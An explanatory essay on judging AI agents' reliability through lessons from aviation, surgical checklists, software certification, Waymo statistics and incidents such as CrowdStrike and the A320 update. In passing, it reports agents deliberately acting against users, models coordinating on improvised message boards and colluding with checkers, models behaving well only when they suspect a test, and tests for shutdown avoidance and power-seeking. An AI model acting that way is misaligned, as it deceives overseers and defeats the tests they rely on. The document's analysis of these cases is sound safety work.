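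AI companies have had warnings too. In May 2026, METR published a report on 44 incidents in which agents from major developers had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder. Several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models behind the attack had been improvising message boards since at least May. The inquiry did not cover whether anyone at the company understood the danger before July. If someone did, a rule requiring somebody to answer reports, like the 90-day deadline in Annex 13, would have helped more than a rule requiring more reports.

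The collision is also a reason to keep investigators separate from regulators. The NTSB could publicly blame the FAA because the two agencies are independent of each other. An AI office that both approved models and investigated their failures would sometimes have to investigate its own decisions.

### When medicine copied aviation

Medicine has borrowed checklists, simulators, confidential reporting and teamwork training from aviation for decades. In 2011 two anaesthetists debated in the medical journal BMJ whether this borrowing had gone too far. James Rogers argued that it had, and that enthusiasts overlooked how much patients and hospitals differ from aircraft and airlines. David Gaba, a pioneer of medical simulation, argued that it had not gone far enough, because hospitals had adopted pieces of aviation's approach without the organization that makes them work.

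The surgical checklist is the best-tested of these practices borrowed from aviation. Surgeons, nurses and anaesthetists stop at set moments to confirm, for example, that they have the right patient and have given antibiotics. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) compared patients treated before and after eight hospitals in eight countries introduced a 19-item checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) made a similar comparison at 101 hospitals, all of which the province had pressed to use a checklist.

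| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size | 3,733 patients before and 3,955 after | 109,341 procedures before and 106,370 after |
| Deaths | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, 0.65% after |
| Complications | 11.0% before, 7.0% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |

The death rate nearly halved in the eight hospitals, but the changes in Ontario were so small that chance could explain them, though the results do not rule out a modest benefit. Neither study assigned hospitals at random, so other changes over the same months could have affected both results. The eight hospitals had also volunteered and had local teams to introduce the checklist and collect the data, whereas many of Ontario's hospitals were responding to a policy.

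Lucian Leape, a leader of the patient-safety movement, thought the likely explanation for Ontario's results was that staff had not really used the checklist. This supports Gaba more than Rogers, because the method seems to have worked where people put effort into it. Ontario's experience is not direct evidence about investigations or incident reports, but a reporting law could easily fail in the same way, with companies filing forms on time and changing little. Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in more than 90% of operations, so the compliance figures showed no sign of a problem. To judge whether AI incident reporting works, a regulator would do better to count how often reported failures recur, at the same company or another.

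## Whether a low failure rate can be shown before use

Incident reports help only after something has gone wrong, but people who would refuse to board a risky plane want evidence that a system is safe before anybody depends on it. Testing the system many times and counting the failures works well for modest targets. A short calculation shows why it can't work for a target like aviation's one in a billion.

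### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time somebody uses it, and that the trials are independent of each other. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a clean record would be a remarkable piece of luck. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%, and ask how large p could be before a clean record became less likely than that:

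(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. If a system completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. After 300 clean trials the rate could still be 1%, because a system that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 300 trials in a row. If the system fails once in n trials, the bound rises to about 4.7/n. The true rate could be much lower than the bound, or even zero, so the bound is not an estimate of the rate.

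The same rule applies to hours of operation. To show that a failure happens at most once per billion hours, engineers need three billion hours without one, or about 340,000 years on one machine. The world's commercial jets flew a combined 78.3 million hours in 2025. At that rate, they would need about 38 years, running the same software throughout.

### Two papers on aircraft software

Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considers a system that may fail on at most one ten-hour flight in a billion. Engineers testing a single copy would expect to wait over a million years to see it fail once. If they tested 10,000 copies at once, the expected wait would be 114 years.

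Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also used data from an earlier experiment on six programs to check whether engineers could save time by fixing each bug and extrapolating from the improvement. As testers removed bugs from one program, the share of inputs on which it failed fell from 98% to under 0.1%. If each program had kept improving at its early pace, finding the last bug needed to reach the target would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Having several programs vote would in theory lower the failure rate, but only if they fail independently, and no feasible test could confirm that at such low rates.

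Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what somebody who knows nothing else about a program should believe after it has run for a while without failing. They used Bayesian statistics, which treats a probability as a degree of belief and updates it as evidence comes in. After t₀ clean hours, the chance that the program survives another t hours is

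t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing, and about a one-in-a-million chance of running another billion. To expect an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, someone must first observe a billion such hours or have other strong reasons for confidence.

Repairing faults doesn't solve this problem. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Repairing one of those faults makes almost no difference to reliability and may introduce a worse fault.

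Neither paper proves that measuring software reliability is impossible. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can do it in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back at their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that the limit varies and complain that other writers credited them with a fixed numerical limit they never proposed. They also note that faster computers have made very long simulated tests practical. The main doubts are then whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the results is correct. Both doubts apply to AI agents, which developers can copy and test by the thousand.

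### What aviation relies on instead

Littlewood and Strigini quote the aviation industry's guidance on aircraft software, which set no numerical limit on software errors because no available method of estimating them deserved enough confidence. Developers instead had to follow good practice and document it. Littlewood and Strigini criticized this approach as requiring a very low failure rate and then, since nobody could prove it, accepting "some other, insufficient method of certification".

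The other evidence still has some value. Engineers keep safety-critical functions simple and separate from the rest of the system, so that they can analyse them and look for ways they could fail dangerously. They also change trusted designs in small steps, so that experience with the old version provides some evidence about the new one.

Experience with similar products is weaker evidence than it sounds. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and somebody has no other information about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it succeeds next time at

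(n + 1) / (n + 2)

If ten out of ten earlier products met their targets, the estimated probability that the next one will is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that it misses. This estimate assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing way to measure such similarity, for example between a system that lands an aircraft automatically and one that transmits the pilot's commands electronically.

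Aviation's approach seems to have worked well overall, but airlines built their safety record by flying. A company that wants to use an AI agent for the first time can copy aviation's simple designs and small steps, but its agent won't have a comparable service record. Language models are also poorly suited to this kind of analysis, because they are opaque and developers soon replace them.

Littlewood and Strigini also suggest designing systems whose safety doesn't depend on the software being that reliable. Under British guidelines for nuclear plants, engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it looked. A plant that needs more safety than that must get the rest from a separate mechanism.

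### Ten thousand clean tests of an AI agent

Most AI agents don't need to meet aviation's target, so testing can do much more to show that they are reliable enough. But agents handle so many tasks that a good test result is less reassuring. Suppose an agent completes 10,000 test tasks without a serious error. By the rule of three, its failure rate could still be 3 in 10,000. If customers give it ten million tasks a day, it could make 3,000 serious errors a day.

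| Clean tests | Highest failure rate they allow | Failures a day at ten million tasks a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 30 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

Thirty million tests at ten cents each would cost $3 million, which a large company could afford for an important product. Marking them is harder, because a task such as "sort out this customer's complaint" has no answer key. The developer would probably have another model mark them. If that model misses half of the serious errors, the developer needs twice as many clean tests for the same bound, and no number of tests will reveal a kind of error that the model never detects.

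The tests must also be independent. Rewording 100 tasks 100 times each yields 10,000 tests, but these cover far fewer situations than 10,000 different tasks would.

### When the tests differ from real use

The calculation assumes that the tests are like a random sample of the tasks the agent will later receive. Littlewood and Strigini made the same assumption about ordinary software, and warned that nobody knew how to predict a program's reliability in one setting from tests in another. The same operating system could be much more reliable at one site than at another.

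The tasks an agent faces change when it gets new users. A developer might test a tax assistant on questions from wage earners, and then find that half of its customers run small businesses. The test results still hold for the wage earners, but the developer knows little about how often the assistant fails on questions from business owners.

Hostile users are a worse problem because they choose their inputs. Suppose one in a million ordinary requests is worded in a way that makes an agent reveal someone's private data. Honest customers sending ten million requests a day would trigger this by accident about ten times a day. A thief can search for wording that works, then use it in every request and sell it to others. A bound on the failure rate that developers calculate from ordinary requests doesn't cover these attacks.

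An update changes the system, so strictly a failure-free record applies only to the version that produced it. Littlewood and Strigini note that running the program again for a long time seems to be the only way to be confident that a repair has added no new fault. A popular agent can do this quickly. At ten million tasks a day, one week without a failure supports a bound of about one failure in 23 million tasks. But customers will have relied on the new version during that week, so the evidence does not come from before use.

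A model that recognises tests undermines failure-rate estimates most directly. If it behaves well whenever it suspects a test, and recognises nine tests in ten, only the tests it mistakes for real work show how it will behave in use. A million clean tests then provide only as much evidence as 100,000 would, so the upper bound on the failure rate is ten times higher. In practice, nobody knows what proportion of tests a model recognises.

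### What 270 million driverless miles show

Driverless cars are the best example so far of an AI system building up a long record in dangerous work. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. The US then had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher, and that distance looked hopelessly out of reach for a test fleet.

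Ten years later, Waymo has driven about that far. The company runs driverless taxis in several American cities and has analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company found 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or worse. Waymo says the 82% reduction amounts to 841 fewer crashes. Its data page gives the other differences, from which the approximate number of crashes can be calculated.

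| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's cars | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any injury | About 1,030 | About 185 | 82% |
| Any airbag deployed | About 435 | About 78 | 82% |
| Serious injury or worse | About 58 | About 3 | 95% |

The evidence about injuries is strong, because chance can't explain a gap between 185 and 1,030. Even the smallest numbers are fairly convincing. A fleet that has three serious crashes is unlikely to have a true rate above about eight over the same distance, and eight would still be 87% below the human figure.

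Waymo made these comparisons itself, but there is some independent support. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by car insurers, studied about 50 million of the company's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, counting crashes serious enough to report to the police. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Waymo did worse than human drivers in only one of the four markets, Austin.

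Waymo (2026) counts fatal and serious injuries together, so the 95% is not a figure for deaths. Its cars were in only about three such crashes, so at most about three were fatal. But at the national rate Kalra and Paddock use, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over the same distance. Waymo's cars have driven just about far enough to show that they are no more deadly than the average American driver, but only if none of those crashes was fatal. To show that they cause 80% fewer deaths, they would need to drive almost 1.4 billion miles without a death.

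The average driver is also the wrong comparison, because the national death rate includes country roads and motorways. Analysts have pointed out that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads the company has mapped in advance, according to Quartz (2026). The death rate for human drivers is probably different on those roads, and Waymo would need to know it for the comparison.

The freeway ban illustrates that a safety record may be a poor guide to new conditions. An earlier version of Waymo's data page compared its cars with human drivers on surface streets, and the company began taking passengers onto California's freeways only in November 2025. Incidents in construction zones led to a restriction in May 2026. Waymo made corrections and gradually resumed freeway rides from late July. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into a construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. Six days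 later the state banned its driverless cars from freeways, also citing a car that had tried to get round police vehicles holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt, so the injury figures would not have included these incidents. The corrections had evidently not worked, and Waymo could find that out only by driving among real roadworks again.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software keeps changing, so a car on the road today may differ from the ones that drove many of those miles. The concern is fair, though only a very bad update would eliminate an 82% advantage. It matters more for deaths, because Waymo would have to combine miles from years of different software versions to have enough data.

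Waymo also got nearly all of this evidence by putting cars on public roads. It could do so responsibly because a crash harms a few people at most, and because the early results on minor crashes gave some indication of what to expect from serious ones.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

The rule of three uses only whether the system failed each test. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have tried to get more information from each test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, build on the fact that a model's answers to the same request vary. A request that draws a harmless answer today might draw a harmful one once in every 10,000 attempts. By asking many times, or by calculating from the model's word probabilities, a developer can estimate that chance even if the model has never given the harmful answer.

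Jones and colleagues then use the most dangerous requests in a test set to estimate how much worse the worst one would be in a larger set. They found that the negative logarithm of the worst request's probability of producing a harmful answer shrinks as a power of the number of requests. In an invented example, the worst of 100 requests has a 10⁻⁸ chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst of 10,000 has a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent halves when the set grows a hundredfold, so if the pattern continues, the worst of a million requests will have a 10⁻² chance, or one in a hundred.

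To test the method, the researchers had a model write requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 requests and compared them with what happened in sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the worst request was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low, which is the dangerous kind of error, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

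Jones and colleagues also tested the method on misaligned choices. They asked a model multiple-choice questions in which one answer meant seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere, and varied its standing instructions 100,000 ways. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. They accept that a model's answers to such questions might not match its behaviour in open-ended work.

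This method improves on counting failures because a developer can use it to anticipate a behaviour that no test has produced. It still relies on the pattern continuing beyond the data. The experiments extrapolated by up to three orders of magnitude, whereas going from 1,000 tests to a billion requests would require six. The developer must also know which behaviour to look for, and the method assumes that the tests and the real requests come from the same pool. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the pools differ, and they note that attackers may adapt.

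### Measuring how agents fail

An agent's average score also hides a lot that its users need to know. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, took aviation and other safety-critical industries as their model and broke reliability into four parts:

- consistency, or whether the agent does the same thing when it repeats a task
- robustness, or whether it copes with reworded instructions and faulty tools
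- predictability, or whether it knows when it is likely to be wrong
- safety, or how often it breaks rules and how much harm that does

The Princeton group, which includes the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, defined twelve measures across these parts. One of them scores the consistency of results. The group ran each task five times and calculated (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails, because users can plan around consistent failure. An agent that succeeds in four of five runs scores 0.36.

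They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general research tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. Accuracy rose a lot over those two years, but reliability improved only slightly overall, with moderate gains on the customer-service tasks and almost none on the research tasks. The agents mostly coped with broken tools, but many did worse when somebody merely reworded the instructions. Newer models were better at judging how likely they were to be right, and they broke fewer rules. Their most common violation in customer service was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

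Engineers who know that a beam holds ten tonnes can infer that it will hold nine. The sensitivity to wording makes this kind of inference less reliable for agents. An agent that handles "cancel my subscription" may still fail on "end my plan", so a clean result on one request is weaker evidence about similar requests.

The study is good evidence that a higher score does not necessarily make an agent dependable, although it used only two sets of tasks and one way of running the agents on each. It provides little evidence about rare disasters. Five runs of 26 tasks make 130 trials, and even if all of them were independent and free of failures, the rule of three would allow a failure rate of up to 2.3%. Rabanser and colleagues also left out deliberate attacks. They sensibly kept safety out of their overall score, since an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does terrible damage in the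 other 1% would otherwise get a good average.

### Enough evidence for one job

A company can still show a low failure rate before use if it defines the job narrowly. Suppose an online shop wants an agent to handle refund requests and will accept at most one wrongful refund of more than $500 per million requests. To show that the agent meets this limit, the shop needs three million requests with no such refund. At 50,000 requests a day, that takes 60 days. The shop risks no money if its staff keep making the decisions during the trial and the agent only records what it would have done. Real requests also resemble later use more closely than invented ones, and the agent is less likely to identify them as a test.

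People would have to check only the refunds above $500. The shop could measure how many errors these checkers miss by slipping in 100 decisions that it knows to be wrong. If they catch 80, the shop needs 3.75 million requests instead of three million, or almost six million if the agent makes one serious error. The shop must keep the same version of the model throughout and should include the weeks after Christmas, when people return presents and the requests are different.

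The trial would cover fraud poorly, because customers who learn that a machine decides their refunds will try new tricks. The shop could hire people to attack the agent and record how long they take to succeed, but that wouldn't give a failure rate, since the next attacker may be cleverer. It would be safer to have the payment program block any refund above $500 until an employee approves it. The shop would then depend on that employee's judgement and on a few lines of ordinary code, which an engineer can read in an afternoon.

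## Whether backups and updates protect software as they protect aircraft

A shop gives its AI agent a backup when it requires an employee to approve large refunds, because the agent and the employee must then both make a mistake before the shop loses much money. Aircraft designers reach very low failure probabilities in the same way. Software companies can also withdraw a faulty update while people are using it. A backup helps only if it rarely fails at the same time as the AI system, and withdrawing an update helps only if somebody can still undo the harm.

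### What a shared cause does to the arithmetic

As with a pair of hydraulic pumps, two control channels that each fail once in 100,000 hours will both fail in the same hour only about once in ten billion hours, if they fail independently. Now suppose that 1% of failures have a cause that disables both channels, such as water leaking onto both. The chance of losing both in this way is

10⁻⁵ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁷

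or one in ten million, which is a thousand times higher. A third channel would lower the chance of three independent failures to 10⁻¹⁵, but it would leave the 10⁻⁷ unchanged if the water reached it too. To meet aviation's limit of one in a billion, the designers would have to ensure that no more than one failure in 10,000 had a shared cause.

Aircraft engineers therefore look for shared causes of failure and try to remove them from the design. McCormick and colleagues give the example of an engine that breaks apart and disables every hydraulic system the flight controls rely on. Engineers can reduce that risk by running the hydraulic lines through different parts of the aircraft. Separating two identical copies of a program does not help in the same way, because both have the same bugs and will fail on any input that triggers one.

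### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

One remedy is to have different people write several programs for the same job and use the output that most of them produce. Engineers call this N-version programming. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Working separately from the same written requirements, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program to determine from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

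Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same test about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). This happened 1,255 times, about 100 standard deviations more than expected. On two of the tests, eight programs failed together.

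About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, the programs had to decide whether three radar echoes lay on a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is either zero or 180 degrees if the points are in line, but more than one student forgot one of those cases. Students at both universities made the same mistakes, so a shared teacher can't explain them. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others.

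They rejected the calculation that assumes the programs fail independently, because a voting system can be much less reliable than that calculation predicts. They did not conclude that voting systems are useless. Their programs were short, and they warned that the result might not extend to other problems.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the entry test. On a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three.

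The average is a bit misleading, though, because 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups of three never failed. The other 5,452 must have averaged about 416 failures each, slightly more than a single program. Voting worked extremely well when the three programs had different faults, but was of little or no use when two of them shared a fault. Somebody choosing three programs would need a large test with known answers to find out which kind of group they had.

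Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tried the same idea on 224 programming problems with 12 models. Single programs were fully correct 88% of the time, and groups of five were correct 91% of the time. That gain was 44% of what it would have been if the programs had failed independently. The share fell below 30% when all the programs in a group came from the same model. Mixing models helped much more than mixing programming languages or rewording the request.

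### Models that choose the same wrong answer

Many companies want several models to vote on an answer without writing a program. The cheapest way is to run one model several times. Because its answers vary, voting can remove occasional errors, but it makes persistent ones more frequent. A majority of three runs will give a certain wrong answer 2.8% of the time if the model gives it in 10% of runs, and 97.2% of the time if the model gives it in 90% of runs.

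Using different models should help more than using copies of the same one, if they make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this with more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. In one data set, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In another data set, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, most of which had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

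Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. The agreement rates also don't measure how often two models get the same question wrong. But two models that give the same wrong answer will outvote a third that is right, whatever the reason they agree.

Buying the models from different companies helps only a little. In the set of 71 models, pairs from the same company had an agreement rate only about two percentage points higher than other pairs, after adjusting for accuracy. Accuracy mattered more, with better models making more similar mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend and warns that as models' mistakes become harder to spot, people will defer more to AI checkers that are increasingly likely to share those mistakes.

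The problem persists in newer models than the ones in those two papers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied models that judge other models' answers and found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider.

### Using one model to check another

Kim and colleagues also used one model as a judge, treating its answers as the answer key for grading other models. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge, because their wrong answers counted as correct whenever the judge had made the same mistake. It lowered the scores of more accurate models, because they got no credit for correctly answering questions the judge had got wrong.

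A different type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, another kind of AI judge, and found that the two made correlated errors, even in each vendor's higher tier. The researchers could not tell why. Shared training is one possibility, but some of the apparent errors may reflect disagreement among the people whose ratings served as the standard.

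Suppose a company's agent makes a serious error in one task in 1,000, and a checking model catches 90% of the errors that engineers plant to test it. If the company assumes the checker does as well on the agent's own errors, it would expect one uncaught error in 10,000 tasks. But the agent's real mistakes are more likely than planted ones to be answers that the checker also rates as plausible. If the checker catches only 40% of them, six tasks in 10,000 will end in an uncaught error. The company should therefore test the checker on mistakes the agent has made, and find those mistakes without using the checker. Kim and colleagues likewise recommend calibrating each pair of model and judge against known correct answers.

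Even the checker in this example removes two-fifths of the errors, so it may well be worth its cost. A check that works differently is usually better. For example, a company can run the agent's code to see what it does, or compare the agent's figures with the bank's records. Such checks still work if the agent and the checking model act together, as the agents did in the Hugging Face incident.

### Forty-three minutes and one in a billion

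Redundancy makes failures rarer, and the people who run software services also try to keep them short. A service with a target of 99.9% availability can be down 0.1% of the time, or about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure condition is one in a billion per flight hour. The software target limits total downtime, while the aviation limit covers how often a failure happens, so the two figures don't show that aviation's standard is a million times stricter.

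The 0.1% is the share of time a service may be unavailable, while the one in a billion is how often a particular failure may destroy an aircraft. An airliner that spends a day in the hangar with a broken pump is unavailable, but it has not had a catastrophic failure. An availability target also does not count harm that a service does while it is running.

An availability target makes sense for a service whose users can wait until it comes back, but not for flight controls, because an aircraft cannot go 43 minutes without them. A company running an AI agent needs to know how often the agent is unavailable and, separately, how often it does something irreversible.

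### CrowdStrike's faulty update

CrowdStrike's security software runs deep inside Windows, where a fault can crash the whole computer. On 19 July 2024 the company released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million machines and disrupted hospitals and airlines. Those machines were under 1% of all Windows devices, according to Microsoft figures in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company already released new versions of its program in stages, starting with its own computers, and let customers stay one or two versions behind. But the faulty update was a data file that specified which suspicious behaviour the program should look for. CrowdStrike used these files to respond quickly to new attacks and did not release them in stages.

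CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the files, which could refer to 21 inputs, and the program, which supplied only 20. Nobody noticed for almost five months because the earlier files, and the ones used in testing, accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program never read it. The July file required a specific value, so the program tried to read an input that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

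CrowdStrike had a separate program that checked each file before release, but it missed the fault because it was also written on the assumption that there would be 21 inputs. An AI model used as a checker may likewise approve a mistake it would have made itself. Customers' backups were exposed to the same fault, since a hospital's spare computer was no help if it had received the same file.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but computers that kept crashing at startup could not reliably download the correction, and it took until 29 July to get about 99% of the machines back online. Releasing the file in stages would probably have prevented most of the damage, because a crash is immediate and easy to detect. CrowdStrike now stages the release of these files and lets customers decide when to install them, but customers who wait are protected later against new attacks.

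### The Airbus A320 correction

Airlines can restore old software too, as long as the aircraft is on the ground. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down on its own at 35,000 feet. It lost only about 100 feet, but 22 people suffered minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), a website that republishes the safety board's records.

Airbus (2025) concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data the flight controls need. EASA, the European aviation regulator, says a software update to one of the onboard computers introduced this weakness. On 28 November, EASA ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before their aircraft carried passengers again. The order covered about 6,000 aircraft, or 60% of the A320 family in service, according to Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes*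 (2025). Most needed only the previous version of the software, which many airlines installed during overnight stops. By 1 December, fewer than 100 aircraft still needed modification, according to Airbus.

| | CrowdStrike | Airbus A320 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known harm before the withdrawal | About 8.5 million computers crashed | 22 people had minor injuries |
| Time until the withdrawal | 78 minutes after release | 29 days after the upset |
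| How the correction reached users | Over the internet | Airlines modified each aircraft on the ground |
| Time to correct nearly everything | About ten days | About three days |

The regulators removed the suspected cause before investigators had confirmed it. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive AD No.: 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency order in July 2026, still calls the computer's malfunction a "possible contributing factor". EASA acted because, in the worst case, a similar movement could overload an aircraft's structure. By contrast, the Comet went back into service in 1954 while the cause of the Elba crash was still unknown.

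The A320's backups partly worked. The autopilot corrected the movement after four or five seconds, but BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue* says the upset probably happened as one flight-control computer took over from another. McCormick and colleagues warn that equipment for managing backups can itself cause a failure.

Going back to an old version can also bring back an old risk. Airbus designed the A320 update to protect against loss of control in flight, according to FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update*. The airlines that removed it presumably gave up some of that protection. An AI provider faces the same choice between risks when a new model has a dangerous fault but also corrects one in the old model.

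### When restoring the old version helps

Suppose a company's agent handles a million tasks a day, and the company gives 1% of them to a new version that deletes a customer's file once in every 1,000 tasks. If engineers notice after a day and restore the old version, the new one will have deleted ten files, compared with 1,000 if it had handled every task. The company can recover most of the lost work from a backup made the night before.

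Suppose the new version sends ten customers' medical records to strangers. Restoring the old version protects everybody else, but it doesn't help those ten people. The staged release was still useful because it limited the leak to ten customers instead of 1,000. It would be much less useful if a single failure were a catastrophe. At one failure per 1,000 tasks, a full release would cause the first failure after about a minute and a half on average, and the 1% trial would only delay it to about two and a half hours.

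Slow detection makes this worse. If the engineers needed a month to notice the leaks, even the 1% trial would expose about 300 people's records. Restoring the old model also does not undo what the new one has produced. If an agent has spent a month writing code with a security hole, customers will still be running that code after the provider withdraws the model.

Backups can make a deletion reversible if the company keeps at least one copy out of the agent's reach, as with the agent's logs. Companies can also delay actions that would otherwise be final. An email system can hold each message for ten minutes, for example, and a payment system can wait a day before sending a large sum. This slows the work, and it helps only if somebody notices the mistake before the delay ends.

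A developer that publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, can't withdraw the model, because anybody can copy the file and run it on their own computers. The developer can publish a corrected version but can't make people use it. EASA could forbid airlines to fly A320s without the correction, and the airlines knew which aircraft to change, whereas nobody has a list of every copy of a published model. Publishing the weights has some safety advantages, since outsiders can study the model and the developer can't break everybody's copy with one bad update. But if the model has a fault that could do serious harm, the developer needs to find it before publication.

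## What certification proves and what it leaves out

CrowdStrike's checking program approved the faulty file because it was written with the same mistaken assumption about the number of inputs. Aviation checks software far more thoroughly before release, but its main method also compares a program with a written description of what the program should do, so it can miss a mistake in the description.

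### How the software standard works

Most developers of aircraft software follow DO-178C, a standard that an industry committee published in 2011. The FAA and EASA accept it as a way of showing that software meets their rules. Safety engineers work out the worst failure condition that the software could contribute to. The severity of that condition determines the software's level, which determines how much the developer must do.

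| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | How much of the code the tests must exercise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition, shown to affect the result by itself |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every decision, both ways |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set amount |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | No set amount |

The developers turn the aircraft maker's requirements into software requirements, and refine those until a programmer can write code from them. They must then trace every requirement to some code and at least one test, and every piece of code back to a requirement. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, notes that code without a requirement counts against the developer even if it works correctly.

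Testers write tests from the requirements, not the code, and then measure which parts of the code the tests ran. If the tests missed a part, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there. At level A, someone other than the author must do many of these checks.

Consider the spoilers, panels on top of the wings that rise after landing to destroy lift and press the aircraft onto its wheels. They must not rise in flight. Suppose the requirement is that they may rise when both main landing gears carry weight, or when the wheels are spinning fast. The code could be a single line:

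may_rise = (left_loaded AND right_loaded) OR wheels_spinning

Four tests are enough for level A.

| Test | Left gear loaded | Right gear loaded | Wheels spinning | Spoilers may rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the left gear and give different results, so the left gear independently affects the result. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for the right gear, and tests 3 and 4 for the wheels. If a programmer typed OR instead of AND, the code would fail tests 2 and 3. At level C, test 1 alone would be enough to run the line, and the mistake would go undetected unless a test written from the requirement caught it.

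The Airbus A320 had a rule much like this one when a Lufthansa flight landed at Warsaw in September 1993, on a wet runway with a tailwind. The right gear touched down about nine seconds before the left, and the wheels did not spin fast enough on the wet surface to satisfy the other condition, so the spoilers stayed down for those nine seconds. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway, and two people died. Investigators mainly blamed the crew's decisions, but also cited design features that had limited the braking. The code met its requirement and would have passed all four tests.

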